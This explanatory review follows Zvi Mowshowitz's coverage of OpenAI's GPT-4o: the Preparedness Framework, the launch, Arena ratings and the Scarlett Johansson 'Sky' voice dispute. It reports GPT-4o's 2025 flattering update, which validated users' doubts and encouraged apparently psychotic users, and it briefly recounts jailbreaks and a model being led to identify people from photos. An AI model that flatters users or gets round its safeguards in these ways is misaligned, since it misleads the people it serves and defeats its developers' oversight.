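# Zvi Mowshowitz on GPT-4o: the May 2024 launch and the August 2024 system card

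## Mowshowitz, GPT-4o and the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI released the AI model GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. It was OpenAI's first model to handle text, images and sound in a single network, and people could use it for free. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, covered it three times that year: at the launch, during the later quarrel over a voice named "Sky", and in August, when OpenAI published its system card, a report on how it had tested the model and what risks it had found. He liked much of the product but had doubts about the safety process behind it. That process followed rules that OpenAI had published five months before the launch, which he had already reviewed almost line by line.

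### The reviewer

Mowshowitz's newsletter, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, carries a long weekly AI update. He says it opens with what language models are good for in daily life, which he calls "mundane utility", and he also covers catastrophic and existential risk. The 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents* introduces him as someone who has tracked AI for as many hours as anyone alive. He gives big releases their own posts. In April 2026 he wrote three about Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, one on the developer's own report, one on capabilities and other people's reactions, and one on the model's welfare. He quotes the developer's document a passage at a time, mixes in posts from engineers, researchers and users, and builds his verdict through comments along the way. Because he works fast, he trims and tidies quotations without marking the changes and admits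 that he cannot check everything. He tells readers to go to the original where it matters.

### The model

OpenAI presented GPT-4o more as a cheaper, more usable model than as a smarter one. The launch announcement, *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), reported that it matched GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's existing top model, on English text and code, and did better on other languages, images and sound. Developers using the API, the interface for building software on top of a model, paid half as much and got answers twice as fast. The savings were larger in some languages because OpenAI had also changed how the model splits text into tokens, the chunks that developers pay for. A short greeting in Gujarati went from 145 tokens to 33, so with the price per token halved, it cost about a ninth as much as before. The same greeting in English went only from 27 tokens to 24.

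The larger technical change was in speech. Before GPT-4o, a spoken conversation with ChatGPT passed through three models. The first transcribed what the user said, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote a reply to the transcript, and the third turned the reply into audio. The average wait was 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4.

A transcript keeps a speaker's words but loses nearly everything else. "I'm fine, thanks" reads the same whether the speaker is cheerful or close to tears. The language model in the middle receives only the transcript, so it can't detect tone, a second speaker or background noise. It also produces only text, and can't laugh, sing or sound sorry. OpenAI trained GPT-4o end to end on text, vision and audio, so one network takes in sound directly and produces sound in return. Training can then teach the network to use tone as well as words. The average response time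 fell to 320 milliseconds, about the pace of human conversation.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) gave a less enthusiastic account of this generation of voice models. They still took turns, waiting for silence before they answered, and a pause for thought or a passing noise could make them speak at the wrong moment. The voice models OpenAI released in July 2026 listen and speak at the same time.

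OpenAI announced most of this in May 2024 but did not release it then. On launch day the public got only text and image input and text output. OpenAI said that audio posed "novel risks" and that it needed weeks or months more for infrastructure, usability and safety work. When it published its *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) on 8 August, the new Advanced Voice Mode was still in a limited alpha test. In those months, most people could judge the voice only from demonstrations.

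### The rules of December 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated 18 December 2023, set the safety rules for GPT-4o's release. OpenAI has since published a second version. The beta covers catastrophic risk, which OpenAI defined as hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or severe harm or death for many people. Other parts of OpenAI's safety work covered biased answers, invented facts and ordinary misuse.

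OpenAI chose four risk categories to track: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats (CBRN); persuasion; and model autonomy, meaning the ability to act, acquire resources and improve itself without a person in charge. Each has four levels. Low means the risk is not yet a significant problem. In CBRN, for instance, a Low model is about as useful as a textbook or a search engine. The other three levels are roughly as follows.

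| Category | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Makes skilled attackers more than twice as fast at key tasks | Develops high-value exploits against hardened targets with no human help, or carries out a whole operation from a detailed plan | Develops working exploits of every severity across all software projects with no human help, or devises and runs new attacks on hardened targets from a goal alone |
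| CBRN | Gives experts meaningfully better help with a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a new threat, or someone with basic training to create one | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or anyone to create a known one, or does the engineering itself once connected to equipment |
| Persuasion | Matches typical human material, such as a newspaper op-ed | Matches a "country-wide change agent" | Can convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest |
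| Model autonomy | Chains varied actions together and acquires resources, or completes well-specified coding tasks in a small repository | Does open-ended machine-learning work that is a significant step towards self-improvement | Survives and replicates in the wild with minimal instruction, or escapes through current security, or does AI research fully on its own |

OpenAI called its own thresholds "speculative" and expected to revise them.

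To place a model on this scale, OpenAI committed to testing it without and then with safeguards. The tests without safeguards look for the worst known case, using prompts tailored to the danger and versions of the model fine-tuned for the particular misuse. OpenAI promised to repeat these tests before, during and after training, including whenever the effective computing power behind a model had more than doubled. Testers then run the same tests with the safeguards on. Both results go on a scorecard with one row for each category.

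The commitments take effect when any single category rises, so a model's overall level is its highest category level. A model rated Low in three categories and High in one is High overall. OpenAI later stated this rule explicitly on its GPT-4o page.

OpenAI may deploy a model only if its score after mitigations is Medium or below, and may develop it further only if that score is High or below. If the score before mitigations reaches High, or OpenAI forecasts that it will, the company must harden its security so that nobody can steal the model and run it without the safeguards.

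Four bodies take part in the decision. The Preparedness team runs the tests, keeps the scorecard and reports monthly. The Safety Advisory Group, whose members OpenAI's leadership appoints, weighs the evidence, and its chair sends a recommendation to the leadership and a copy to the board of directors. Leadership, meaning the chief executive or a delegate, makes the decision, which the board may reverse. OpenAI added that leadership can act without the advisory group, which cannot "filibuster".

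In one of OpenAI's worked examples, the Preparedness team finds that a newly trained model is High in persuasion. The advisory group accepts the finding, which blocks deployment and triggers tighter security, most likely against foreign disinformation groups. The teams agree on mitigations, leadership approves them and the board lets the decision stand. Further tests rate the mitigated model Medium, and an outside audit confirms the rating, though OpenAI noted that this assumes competent auditors exist. OpenAI then deploys the model.

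### Mowshowitz's verdict on the rules

That same month Mowshowitz wrote in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that he was "very happy" the document existed and that it had exceeded his expectations. He compared it with the Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic, a rival developer, and preferred OpenAI's testing schedule because OpenAI had committed to new tests at every doubling of computing power, rather than at every fourfold increase as Anthropic had. He thought Anthropic was ahead on protecting the model itself from theft. He also wanted a commitment to publish the evaluation reports. OpenAI's clause on visibility covered its board and staff but did not mention the public.

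Mowshowitz found much of the text too vague to apply. He called the CBRN levels "a bit of a mess" because he saw little difference between enabling an undergraduate and enabling anyone at all. He gave persuasion an "incomplete" because the text didn't specify how many people a model must persuade, of what, and under what conditions, to count as High. A biologist whose thread he cited went further and called the proposed evaluations nonsense. Mowshowitz thought this was too harsh, since the document wasn't meant as a laboratory protocol, but he agreed that nobody could run the tests from it as written.

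Mowshowitz's most serious complaint was that the Critical thresholds were too high. In autonomy, he called each of the three Critical conditions a five-alarm fire and would have halted development at High. His case on cybersecurity is weaker than it looks. He paraphrased one Critical condition as new attacks on "all hardened targets" and asked OpenAI to add the word "many". But OpenAI's sentence doesn't contain "all", and a model that could break into a handful of such targets would arguably meet the condition. He has a point about the other condition, which does require exploits "across all software projects", because a model that could break half the world's software would not meet it.

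Mowshowitz responded "No no no no no!" to the rule on further development, which let OpenAI keep training a model with Critical abilities as long as mitigations brought its score back down to High. He argued that a company that trains a model to Critical and then applies safeguards has already built a Critical system, which somebody might steal, or which might do damage during training or fool the people checking whether the safeguards work. He wanted development to stop as soon as the next stretch of training could plausibly reach Critical before any mitigation. OpenAI's rule partly addresses this concern because it also covers models the company forecasts will reach Critical, but it still allows training to continue after mitigation. The two positions differ on whether safeguards should count for anything at that level. For persuasion at least, Mowshowitz's position seems stronger, because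 the people who certify the safeguards are themselves exposed to the model.

He welcomed the board's explicit power to reverse a decision. A month earlier OpenAI's board had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who was back within days, and Mowshowitz observed that directors now had a less drastic option. But he wanted more veto points. The structure treated decisions to proceed and decisions to halt the same way, while he would have required all four bodies to approve anything risky and given each an emergency stop button. He cited the space shuttle Challenger, where engineers could advise against the launch but could not prevent it. The clause about filibusters supports his view. An advisory group that management appoints and may bypass can only warn, which leaves the board as the only check from outside management.

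Mowshowitz thought all of this would matter less if OpenAI followed the spirit of the framework, and that no wording could make the framework work if the company treated the tests as boxes to tick. His example was OpenAI's sample scorecard, in which a hypothetical model's persuasion score fell from Medium to Low after mitigations. He pointed out that if the mitigation was training the model to refuse political requests, the score would drop, but the model would be just as able to persuade people of everything else.

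Because of the same worry, Mowshowitz distinguished two cases that OpenAI's deployment limit treats alike. He mostly agreed that a model that just reaches Medium is fine to release, but he did not agree at all that a model is fine to release because it "has not met High in internal tests". He preferred a continuous scale, with Low at 1 and Critical at 4, and had tried out his own decimal ratings on GPT-4 Turbo. On that scale Medium runs from 2.0 to just under 3, and he could accept the rule if it meant a solid 2.0 but not if it meant a 2.9.

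Mowshowitz imagined a future model that helped large numbers of moderately skilled people carry out serious cyberattacks that had been beyond them, as long as they kept prompting it. The framework rates a model High in cybersecurity only if it can work "without human intervention", so this one would count as Medium and OpenAI could deploy it. He thought it far from obvious that OpenAI should. Testing could also underestimate the risk, because no small team, however skilled, can draw out everything a model can do in the way that the whole internet will after release. A model that tests at 2.9, just short of High, may turn out to be a 3 in use, and he wanted the thresholds low enough to allow for that. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o the following May, it reported that the model "does not score above Medium risk" in any category, which does not distinguish a 2.0 from a 2.9.

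## His review of the May 2024 launch

Mowshowitz published his review in the week of the launch, when OpenAI had revealed little about the model's safety beyond that ceiling of Medium. He was mostly unworried, because he did not think GPT-4o was much smarter than GPT-4 Turbo, though it was faster and cheaper and could take audio input. "This is the kind of AI progress I can get behind," he wrote. In his view, existential risk grows with a model's intelligence, so a release that makes existing intelligence more useful in everyday life benefits people and adds very little of that risk.

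He thought much of the benefit was already available. ChatGPT's speed had clearly more than doubled, exceeding the twofold increase OpenAI advertised to developers. Free users gained most because they moved from GPT-3.5 to some use of GPT-4o, and he expected public opinion of AI to shift as they tried it. He also inferred that OpenAI's own costs had fallen by far more than half, because otherwise it could hardly have offered the model for free on that scale.

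His premise about GPT-4o was reasonable. Ian Hogarth, chair of the UK's AI Safety Institute, called the launch another ChatGPT moment for the user experience, but explicitly not for the underlying capabilities. His premise about where danger comes from is easier to dispute. It works for biological weapons, because a model that can't help design a pathogen still can't if it answers faster. It works less well for autonomy, because people can run more copies of a cheap, fast model on the same budget and give it more to do. Mowshowitz himself expected people to hand AI control of their computers.

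He also left out how a popular product helps OpenAI build its next model. Free users supply data, which he named as a good reason for OpenAI to offer GPT-4o at a loss, and paying users supply money. OpenAI can use both to develop the smarter system that would worry him. The economist James Miller, whom he quoted, took the falling costs as a sign that the singularity, a runaway acceleration of technology, was a bit closer. "Minimal" is a fair word for the catastrophic risk from GPT-4o itself, but Mowshowitz did not estimate how much the release would speed up AI development.

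### Arena votes and altered riddles

GPT-4o's rating on the Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, did not fit well with the claim that it was not much smarter. Arena users ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings like those in chess. GPT-4o led GPT-4 Turbo by about as much as Claude Opus, then Anthropic's best model, led the mid-sized Claude Sonnet. Mowshowitz took this to mean that GPT-4o was at least a "4.25"-class model. Most of its gains on fixed benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers, were modest, and its score fell on a reading test called DROP.

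William Fedus of OpenAI pointed out that easy questions limit how far ahead a better model's rating can get. If voters find both answers equally good on 80 per cent of questions and split evenly, and the stronger model wins all the rest, it gets 60 per cent of the votes, a lead of about 70 rating points. Making the model smarter can't increase that lead until users ask harder questions.

Mowshowitz saw that style could also inflate a rating. If two models are equally able but voters choose the friendlier one on 60 per cent of those easy questions, it wins 58 per cent overall and leads by about 56 points. Nobody could tell a much smarter model from a slightly more charming one by the ranking alone. He suspected that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on users' yes-or-no feedback, and that this made it tell people what they wanted to hear and seem stronger than it was. His reassurance about risk depends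 on this suspicion more than he acknowledged, because if the votes measured ability, GPT-4o was a real step up in intelligence.

Mowshowitz looked for signs that OpenAI had gained the votes by accepting worse performance elsewhere, and found some. In an old riddle, a boy's father has just died, and a surgeon refuses to operate on the boy because "he's my son". The answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Riley Goodside, an engineer known for testing prompts, gave GPT-4o a version in which the surgeon is plainly the boy's father, and it still answered that the surgeon was the mother. The AI researcher known as Davidad got similar failures with an altered Monty Hall problem, and showed other models answering such altered riddles correctly. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had not patched the famous riddles, because the weakness stayed visible. He also noticed that GPT-4o often answered a user's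 previous question again along with the new one.

The developer Sully Omarr spent an hour running variations of one prompt through GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. GPT-4 Turbo passed all 50 times, while GPT-4o failed about 35 times out of 50. Another user replied that Omarr had probably tailored his prompts to the older model. Omarr agreed and was already rewriting them, but he still found GPT-4o "a lot dumber". In a later informal comparison, Coagulopath's *The Fate of GPT-4o*, the original GPT-4 could correctly date a fan-made addition to a computer game, but the November 2024 version of GPT-4o showed no knowledge of it.

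These small tests don't show that OpenAI trained GPT-4o to win votes. As Mowshowitz said, any new model has new weak spots. A model trained on too many copies of the surgeon riddle could fail the altered version whatever its developers intended.

### The voice and the maths lesson

Mowshowitz prefers typing and can't understand why his wife talks to her iPhone, but he called GPT-4o's voice a giant leap because the model replied at the speed of conversation and let the user interrupt. He was more interested in what it could hear than in how it sounded, and he expected a model that caught a speaker's tone to give better answers and translations. The researcher Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects, his newsletter on AI models, called the demos "truly incredible" and thought the week's improvements were meaningful but hard to benchmark.

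The personality was another matter, and Mowshowitz wrote that it filled him with rage. In OpenAI's videos GPT-4o chuckles at a dad joke and congratulates a blind user on hailing a taxi. He shuddered at the banter and the show of delight around each answer, and he had a practical objection too, since the chatter wastes time. He presumed that OpenAI kept it because people like it and vote for it on the Arena, or because it made for better publicity. Users might be able to turn it off with custom instructions, standing requests that ChatGPT applies to every conversation, but he expected that the vast majority never would. Some listeners were more struck by whom the voice resembled, and "sounds like Scarlett Johansson" is one of the abilities listed in Strange Loop Canon's *How do you compete in providing intelligence?*

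In the maths demo, Sal Khan, founder of the teaching site Khan Academy, had GPT-4o coach his son Imran through a simple problem about a right-angled triangle. The economics writer Noah Smith said we had invented the "illustrated primer", the interactive book that educates a girl in Neal Stephenson's novel *The Diamond Age*. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, called the demo a great example of why the world needs as much AI progress as possible.

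Mowshowitz asked whether they had watched the same video. He saw a boy who was lost, or acting lost, and a tutor that named the parts of the triangle, let him mumble through and praised him. Benjamin Riley, who writes about AI and education, went through the recording and also found that GPT-4o interrupted Imran while he was thinking about what a hypotenuse is and called the angle alpha "side alpha". This happened even though the problem was easy, the teaching was one-to-one and the student was a leading educator's son. Mowshowitz added that a willing student with a teacher beside him doesn't need AI.

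OpenAI chose this video to show the model at its best, so the slips matter more than they would in an ordinary lesson. But the video doesn't show how much a pupil would learn from such a tutor over a term. Mowshowitz liked the idea in principle and was happy for his own children to try it.

### The flattery of April 2025

Eleven months later, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users. The company finished rolling out the update on 25 April 2025 and began removing it on the 28th. Besides praising users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Transformer's *The dangers of sycophancy* describes cases in which the model encouraged people who appeared to be having psychotic episodes. Many users seemed to like the flattery. In a post quoted by VentureBeat (2025), Altman conceded that the last couple of updates had made the personality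 "too sycophant-y and annoying".

OpenAI traced the fault to the later stages of training. In these stages, OpenAI first trains the model to imitate good answers. The model then writes its own answers, which OpenAI scores on several reward signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and popular with users. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the weight on each signal shapes the model's behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

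OpenAI then let a small number of users try the new version, and they liked it. Some of its expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, and no formal test before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI sided with the users and released the version, which it later said was the wrong decision. Mowshowitz's worry about the Arena might have prepared the company for this choice.

Semafor's *ChatGPT’s latest model ‘noticeably more sycophantic’* (2025) brought Mowshowitz's view to a wider audience. He thought OpenAI was "optimizing for engagement" and heading towards increasingly misaligned models, whose behaviour departs from what people really want. He thought a model that tries to fool people does limited harm while it is bad at it, but he did not expect models to stay bad at it. When OpenAI published its fuller account in May, he thanked the company and then criticised the process in detail.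 He wanted the expert testers to have a veto, and he wanted a test for every behaviour that OpenAI's published rules for its models require. OpenAI promised that doubts like the testers' could block future releases, which he accepted as a form of veto. But he found no promise to stop using thumbs-up data as a reward, and he thought OpenAI should use such data only to assess a model.

The episode confirms the mechanism he had described in 2024. Rewarding a model for users' approval can make it tell them what they want to hear, and OpenAI says that this probably happened. The episode is much weaker evidence about the model he was reviewing then. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, and it fixed the problem by going back to an earlier version. Mowshowitz and Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, understood the company to mean that it had never before used thumbs-up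 and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. If so, the launch model's manner can't have come from training on them. But *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter notice OpenAI published a few days earlier, describes such ratings as an ordinary part of how the company teaches its models. VentureBeat also quoted an OpenAI model designer who blamed the problem on the system message, the standing instructions that OpenAI gives the model.

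Mowshowitz guessed that OpenAI had tuned GPT-4o for the Arena ranking, but this is unconfirmed, since neither of OpenAI's two accounts mentions the Arena. The AI researcher Herbie Bradley, whom Mowshowitz quoted that May, thought the Arena had been a terrible target for AI companies for at least a year. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) discussed the episode together with a backlash against the Arena, and argued that the training method was far from the whole problem.

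Flattery has continued since that update. Anthropic studied how people ask its model Claude for personal guidance and found sycophancy in 38 per cent of conversations about spirituality and 25 per cent of those about relationships, according to figures that Willison, a software developer, quoted in May 2026. In *Advanced AI sycophancy*, Goedecke suspects that newer models have become better at flattering clever office workers without their noticing, though he has no measurements.

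### Google's announcements

Google held I/O, its yearly developer conference, the day after the GPT-4o launch, and Mowshowitz covered the two events together. In his view, Google had announced nearly everything except a smarter model. Project Astra was an early assistant that could talk about what it saw through a phone's camera. Gemini 1.5 Flash was a fast model that cost $0.35 per million input tokens, compared with $5 for GPT-4o. Gemini 1.5 Pro would accept 2 million tokens at once. Google also showed new image, video and music generators, a detector for scam phone calls, and Gemini inside Gmail, Docs and Android.

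Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had the better voice feature and a better and faster text model, but found Google's list more comprehensive. He gave OpenAI most of the space because people could use GPT-4o for text that day, which was unusual. Kate Lee of the newsletter *Every* observed that customers could use few of the products shown that week.

Mowshowitz called much of the rest "sand." Google had partly faked an earlier Gemini demo, and this time it said it had filmed Astra in real time. Mowshowitz believed this, but noted that outsiders didn't know how carefully Google had picked the questions. He had the same doubt about OpenAI's voice videos, and thought that if they were the best of many, they were unimpressive.

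So Mowshowitz declined to name a winner. Malik (2024), in *How OpenAI Stole Google's Thunder*, wrote that OpenAI won the week's publicity, while according to an article in Fortune (2024), Google's strength was in the products people already use and the data from them. Mowshowitz was right to be cautious about demos, but he might have been more cautious about OpenAI's schedule. He credited the company with bringing out its new modalities within a few weeks, but in August the voice was still in a limited test.

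### Marcus and the missing GPT-5

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, thought the important fact about the launch was the absence of GPT-5. He argued that OpenAI would have shown GPT-5 if it had it. Fourteen months had passed since GPT-4, the new model's benchmark scores were close to GPT-4 Turbo's, and OpenAI had presumably turned to new features because it didn't know how to make the next big advance. He saw each further day without a GPT-5-level model, from OpenAI or its rivals, as evidence of diminishing returns.

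Mowshowitz agreed that the wait for GPT-5 was evidence of slowing progress but disputed how much. He argued that a wait is informative only if it would be surprising when progress is healthy, and 14 months was not surprising, since almost three years had passed between GPT-3 and GPT-4. He also gave reasons why OpenAI might have a GPT-5 and hold it back. A smarter model needs months of tuning and safety testing, as GPT-4 did. It would also be slow and expensive to run, some customers would use it to train competitors, and the computing power might earn more serving GPT-4o.

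He then said people should update very little until about 18 months after GPT-4 (September 2024). He would make a large update only from about 24 months (March 2025), and at three years he would presume a serious problem.

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, almost 29 months after GPT-4. This was before Mowshowitz's last deadline but well into the period in which he had said he would update. Anyone who watched only for the name would have been most pessimistic in the spring of 2025, even though OpenAI released o3 that April. o3 was much stronger than o1-preview, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering, which had come out in September 2024. Mowshowitz had written of a "5-level model" rather than a product name, so he could count these models, but he hadn't said what level 5 would look like. Marcus was right that the next numbered model was not close, but his inference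 about diminishing returns was wrong, because capabilities kept rising quickly through 2025 and 2026.

### Faces, voices and persuasion

Under the heading "Safety First", Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI's risk ratings seemed right "based on what else we know". He was judging from the model's general ability, since OpenAI had not yet published the tests behind the ratings. He was glad that the company had checked, and that more than 70 outside experts had looked for ways the model could do harm. But he wanted to see more of the process, as he had in December.

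He approved of releasing text and images first and sound later because, if the new risks come from new modalities, adding them one at a time gives OpenAI a chance to notice trouble. He thought this helped only a little. People take time to work out what a new ability is good for, so a danger may appear long after the release of the modality that made it possible.

His own examples showed gaps in the existing safeguards. Pliny the Prompter, who specialises in getting models to break their rules, posted what he said was a full jailbreak four minutes into OpenAI's presentation. GPT-4o was also not supposed to identify people from photographs, but Goodside got it to name Barack Obama in a collage. The writer Patrick McKenzie showed it an old badge photo, asked which company the style suggested, and got his own name and his former employer. McKenzie concluded that a list of forbidden acts is a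 poor way to restrain something that doesn't think as you do. Another commentator Mowshowitz quoted expected that AIs would do most of the jailbreaking in future, and that one good at it could quickly take control of many others. Mowshowitz agreed that this could be a problem. Fairly simple methods already worked on every major model, so getting a jailbroken model to jailbreak a different one did not seem hard to him.

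Mowshowitz identified persuasion as the everyday danger. Companies might use GPT-4o to read faces, body language and tone of voice and base decisions on the results, or to become much better at changing people's minds. The policy analyst Dean Ball had noticed that the EU's AI Act, as written, seemed to bar AI with these features from business and education. Mowshowitz was content to deal with the problem when it arrived, but he told readers to watch for it.

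Mowshowitz was right about persuasion but probably too focused on the camera and microphone. One Useful Thing's *Personality and Persuasion* describes a replicated study in which three rounds of conversation with the older GPT-4 weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, and the effect was still there three months later. The flattering update of 2025 didn't depend on reading faces either. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, OpenAI removed "mass manipulation" from its pre-deployment risk framework on 15 April 2025, nine days before it began rolling out that update.

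## The Sky voice and OpenAI's credibility, May to July 2024

Six days after the launch, OpenAI withdrew Sky, the voice it had used to demonstrate GPT-4o, because many people thought it sounded like the actress Scarlett Johansson. Mowshowitz had just judged the model nearly harmless, and the dispute did not change that view. But it made him much less willing to believe what OpenAI said, and by July he also distrusted its safety testing.

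### The order of events

In the 2013 film *Her*, Johansson voiced Samantha, an operating system that a lonely man falls in love with. Altman has called it his favourite film about AI. According to OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024), casting for ChatGPT's voices began on 10 May 2023 and drew more than 400 submissions in under a week. The casting team cut these to 14, and OpenAI eventually chose five. The actors recorded in San Francisco in June and July. On 11 September Altman spoke to Johansson about becoming a sixth voice. She declined a week later, and on 25 September OpenAI released the five voices, including Sky.

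Altman contacted Johansson's agent again two days before the GPT-4o launch by her account, and three days before by OpenAI's. He and Johansson had still not spoken on 13 May, when OpenAI demonstrated the model with Sky's voice and Altman posted the word "her" on X. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, denied that the company had patterned any voice on the film *Her* and said she had needed to go and listen to Johansson's voice. Johansson's lawyers sent two letters asking how OpenAI had made Sky's voice. OpenAI paused Sky on 19 May but insisted that it was another actress's natural speaking voice.

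The next day, in NPR's *Scarlett Johansson says she is 'shocked, angered' over new ChatGPT voice* (2024), Johansson said her closest friends could not tell Sky from her, and that she took Altman's post as a hint that the likeness was deliberate. Altman replied that OpenAI had cast Sky's actress before he approached Johansson and had never intended the voice to resemble hers. He apologised for not communicating better.

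### Mowshowitz's case against OpenAI

Mowshowitz's *Do Not Mess With Scarlett Johansson*, written within days of Johansson's statement, accused OpenAI of "lying its ass off". He began with facts he thought nobody disputed. Altman had asked Johansson to voice ChatGPT because of *Her*, she had refused, and he had asked again and then posted the film's title. OpenAI had meanwhile offered a voice that most people found similar to hers and called the similarity a coincidence. Mowshowitz gave GPT-4o some of this evidence along with OpenAI's denials, and it put the chance of a coincidence below 10 per cent. That figure is weak evidence because, as he admitted, the answer depends on how one presents the facts.

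Mowshowitz left open whether OpenAI had cast the actress because she sounded like Johansson, whether the actress had tried to imitate her, and whether OpenAI had adjusted the recordings to bring them closer. He assumed that OpenAI had not trained the voice on Johansson herself, but did not rule it out. He thought the company could have got very close just by choosing well, since it had 400 auditions for five places. AI would then let it make that voice say anything, anywhere, for almost nothing. If the law allowed this, he argued, performers would have almost no protection left.

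He also accused OpenAI of breaking its own rule. In a March 2024 statement on Voice Engine, its technology for imitating a particular speaker's voice, the company had said that any broad deployment of synthetic voices should come with a "no-go voice list" to block voices "too similar to prominent figures". Mowshowitz wrote that, politicians aside, Johansson would have been the first name on his list.

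The timing weakens this charge a little, because OpenAI published the position six months after it released Sky. It also seems to have been thinking of tools that let customers make new voices. But OpenAI has since said that Voice Engine powered ChatGPT's Voice Mode from September 2023, and it gave Sky a far larger audience about six weeks after publishing the position. The list would also have covered accidental resemblances. OpenAI defended Sky by saying that AI voices should not "deliberately" mimic a celebrity, a weaker standard than the one it had proposed in March. Mowshowitz was right that the company had not followed its own principle, whatever it had intended with Sky.

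He concluded from two American cases that Johansson could sue. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Company*, the singer Bette Midler had refused to perform one of her songs for a car advert, so Ford hired an impersonator. Ford had permission from the song's copyright holder, and the trial court found no legal principle that protected her voice. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed in 1988. It held that a famous singer's distinctive voice is part of her identity, and that a company may not deliberately imitate it to sell a product without her consent.

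In *Waits v. Frito-Lay*, a Los Angeles jury awarded the singer Tom Waits $2.475 million in 1990 over a radio advert for Doritos. A copywriter had played a Waits song to Frito-Lay executives while preparing the advert. The agency hired a man who imitated Waits in his stage act, and he sounded so much like Waits that the agency's supervisors consulted a lawyer, who advised caution.

Mowshowitz thought Sky directly paralleled Midler's case, in which a company asked, was told no and went ahead anyway. He found it hard to see a jury siding with OpenAI, even if the actress had used her natural voice without any instructions.

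He liked Altman's original idea, though. He wanted people to be able to buy or rent Johansson's voice if she chose to offer it, ideally with most or all of the money going to her, and to choose someone else's if she didn't. He also saw the dispute as an early case of a wider problem. Many rules work only because breaking them takes effort and risks a bad reputation, and AI removes much of that effort. Anyone could already get voice cloning tools, so nobody could withdraw them, but he thought the harm was limited enough for society to adjust as problems appeared.

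### What the records showed

On 22 May OpenAI added Altman's approaches to its published timeline, and the Washington Post's *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show* supplied much of the evidence that Mowshowitz had lacked. The casting flier asked for non-union actors who sounded between 25 and 45 and had warm, engaging, charismatic voices, but didn't ask for someone who sounded like Johansson. OpenAI hired Sky's actress months before Altman first contacted Johansson, and her agent said the company had never mentioned Johansson or *Her* to the actress. The Post listened to brief recordings of the actress's first voice test and found that her natural voice sounded identical to Sky. Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, said Murati alone made the decisions and Altman was travelling for much of the casting.

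The dates weaken the comparison with Midler. Ford hired an impersonator because Midler had refused, whereas OpenAI had already recorded Sky when it approached Johansson. Mowshowitz's list of undisputed facts said that Johansson refused before the voice was created. He also wrote that OpenAI had gone ahead two days after she turned it down "again", although by her own account she and Altman had not yet talked. His post contained a clue to the real order in a quote from Nitasha Tiku, who wrote the Post report. She recalled telling an OpenAI executive at a demonstration in September 2023 that Sky sounded like Johansson. He replied that this was not intentional.

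The records also support OpenAI on most of Mowshowitz's open questions. If the actress naturally sounds like Sky, OpenAI had little reason to alter her voice or train on Johansson's, and she had no need to imitate anyone. But the records don't rule out that somebody at OpenAI preferred her because she sounded like Johansson, since they could have done so without mentioning Johansson to her.

Mowshowitz relied on this possibility in *OpenAI: Fallout* (28 May 2024). He now accepted that OpenAI had probably not told the actress to imitate anyone, and that Sky might simply be her own voice. He still thought the company might have searched 400 candidates for a match, and he called it absurd for Jang to say that the two women sounded nothing alike. He rejected the idea that critics owed OpenAI an apology, unless they had accused it of something the Post's report contradicted, and his view of the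 company's honesty did not change. The technology writer M.G. Siegler gave the documents more weight and thought, in *'Sky' Speaks!*, that they made OpenAI's case "for now".

Three days after that post, NPR published *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT* (2024). NPR had asked a speech laboratory at Arizona State University to compare Sky with about 600 professional actresses, using AI models that measure how alike two voices are. Johansson was closer to Sky than 98 per cent of the others, so about a dozen were closer still. Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell often scored higher than Johansson. Sky was slightly higher-pitched and more expressive, Johansson was breathier, and the analysis put their vocal tracts at the same length. In June, IT Brew's *Synthetic media expert finds no voice match between Scarlett Johansson’s real voice* (2024) reported a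 second analysis, which found no match.

So the resemblance listeners heard was real, but it could have arisen by chance. If OpenAI had chosen a voice at random, any given actress in the study would have had roughly a one in fifty chance of ranking as high as Johansson did. A coincidence was more likely than that because OpenAI chose several voices and asked for warmth and charisma.

The evidence shows that OpenAI was not candid, but not that it lied about how it made Sky. Its post of 19 May described the casting at length and left out Altman's attempts to hire Johansson, so the public learned of them from her. Altman's "her" post also fits badly with the claim that nobody intended a likeness, although he may have meant only that people could now talk to a computer as they do in the film. Mark Humphrey, an intellectual property lawyer, told the Washington Post that this post and Altman's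 approaches to Johansson counted against OpenAI, but that a jury would probably have to decide whether people could identify Sky as Johansson. Mitch Glazier, head of the Recording Industry Association of America, compared her position with Midler's and thought she might have a strong case.

One of Mowshowitz's readers argued that a company should be free to hire an actor who happens to sound like a star, provided it doesn't train on the star's voice. A commentary from CASMI, an AI safety centre at Northwestern University, called the law ambiguous but held that OpenAI needed explicit permission to use a voice so close to Johansson's, however it had obtained that voice.

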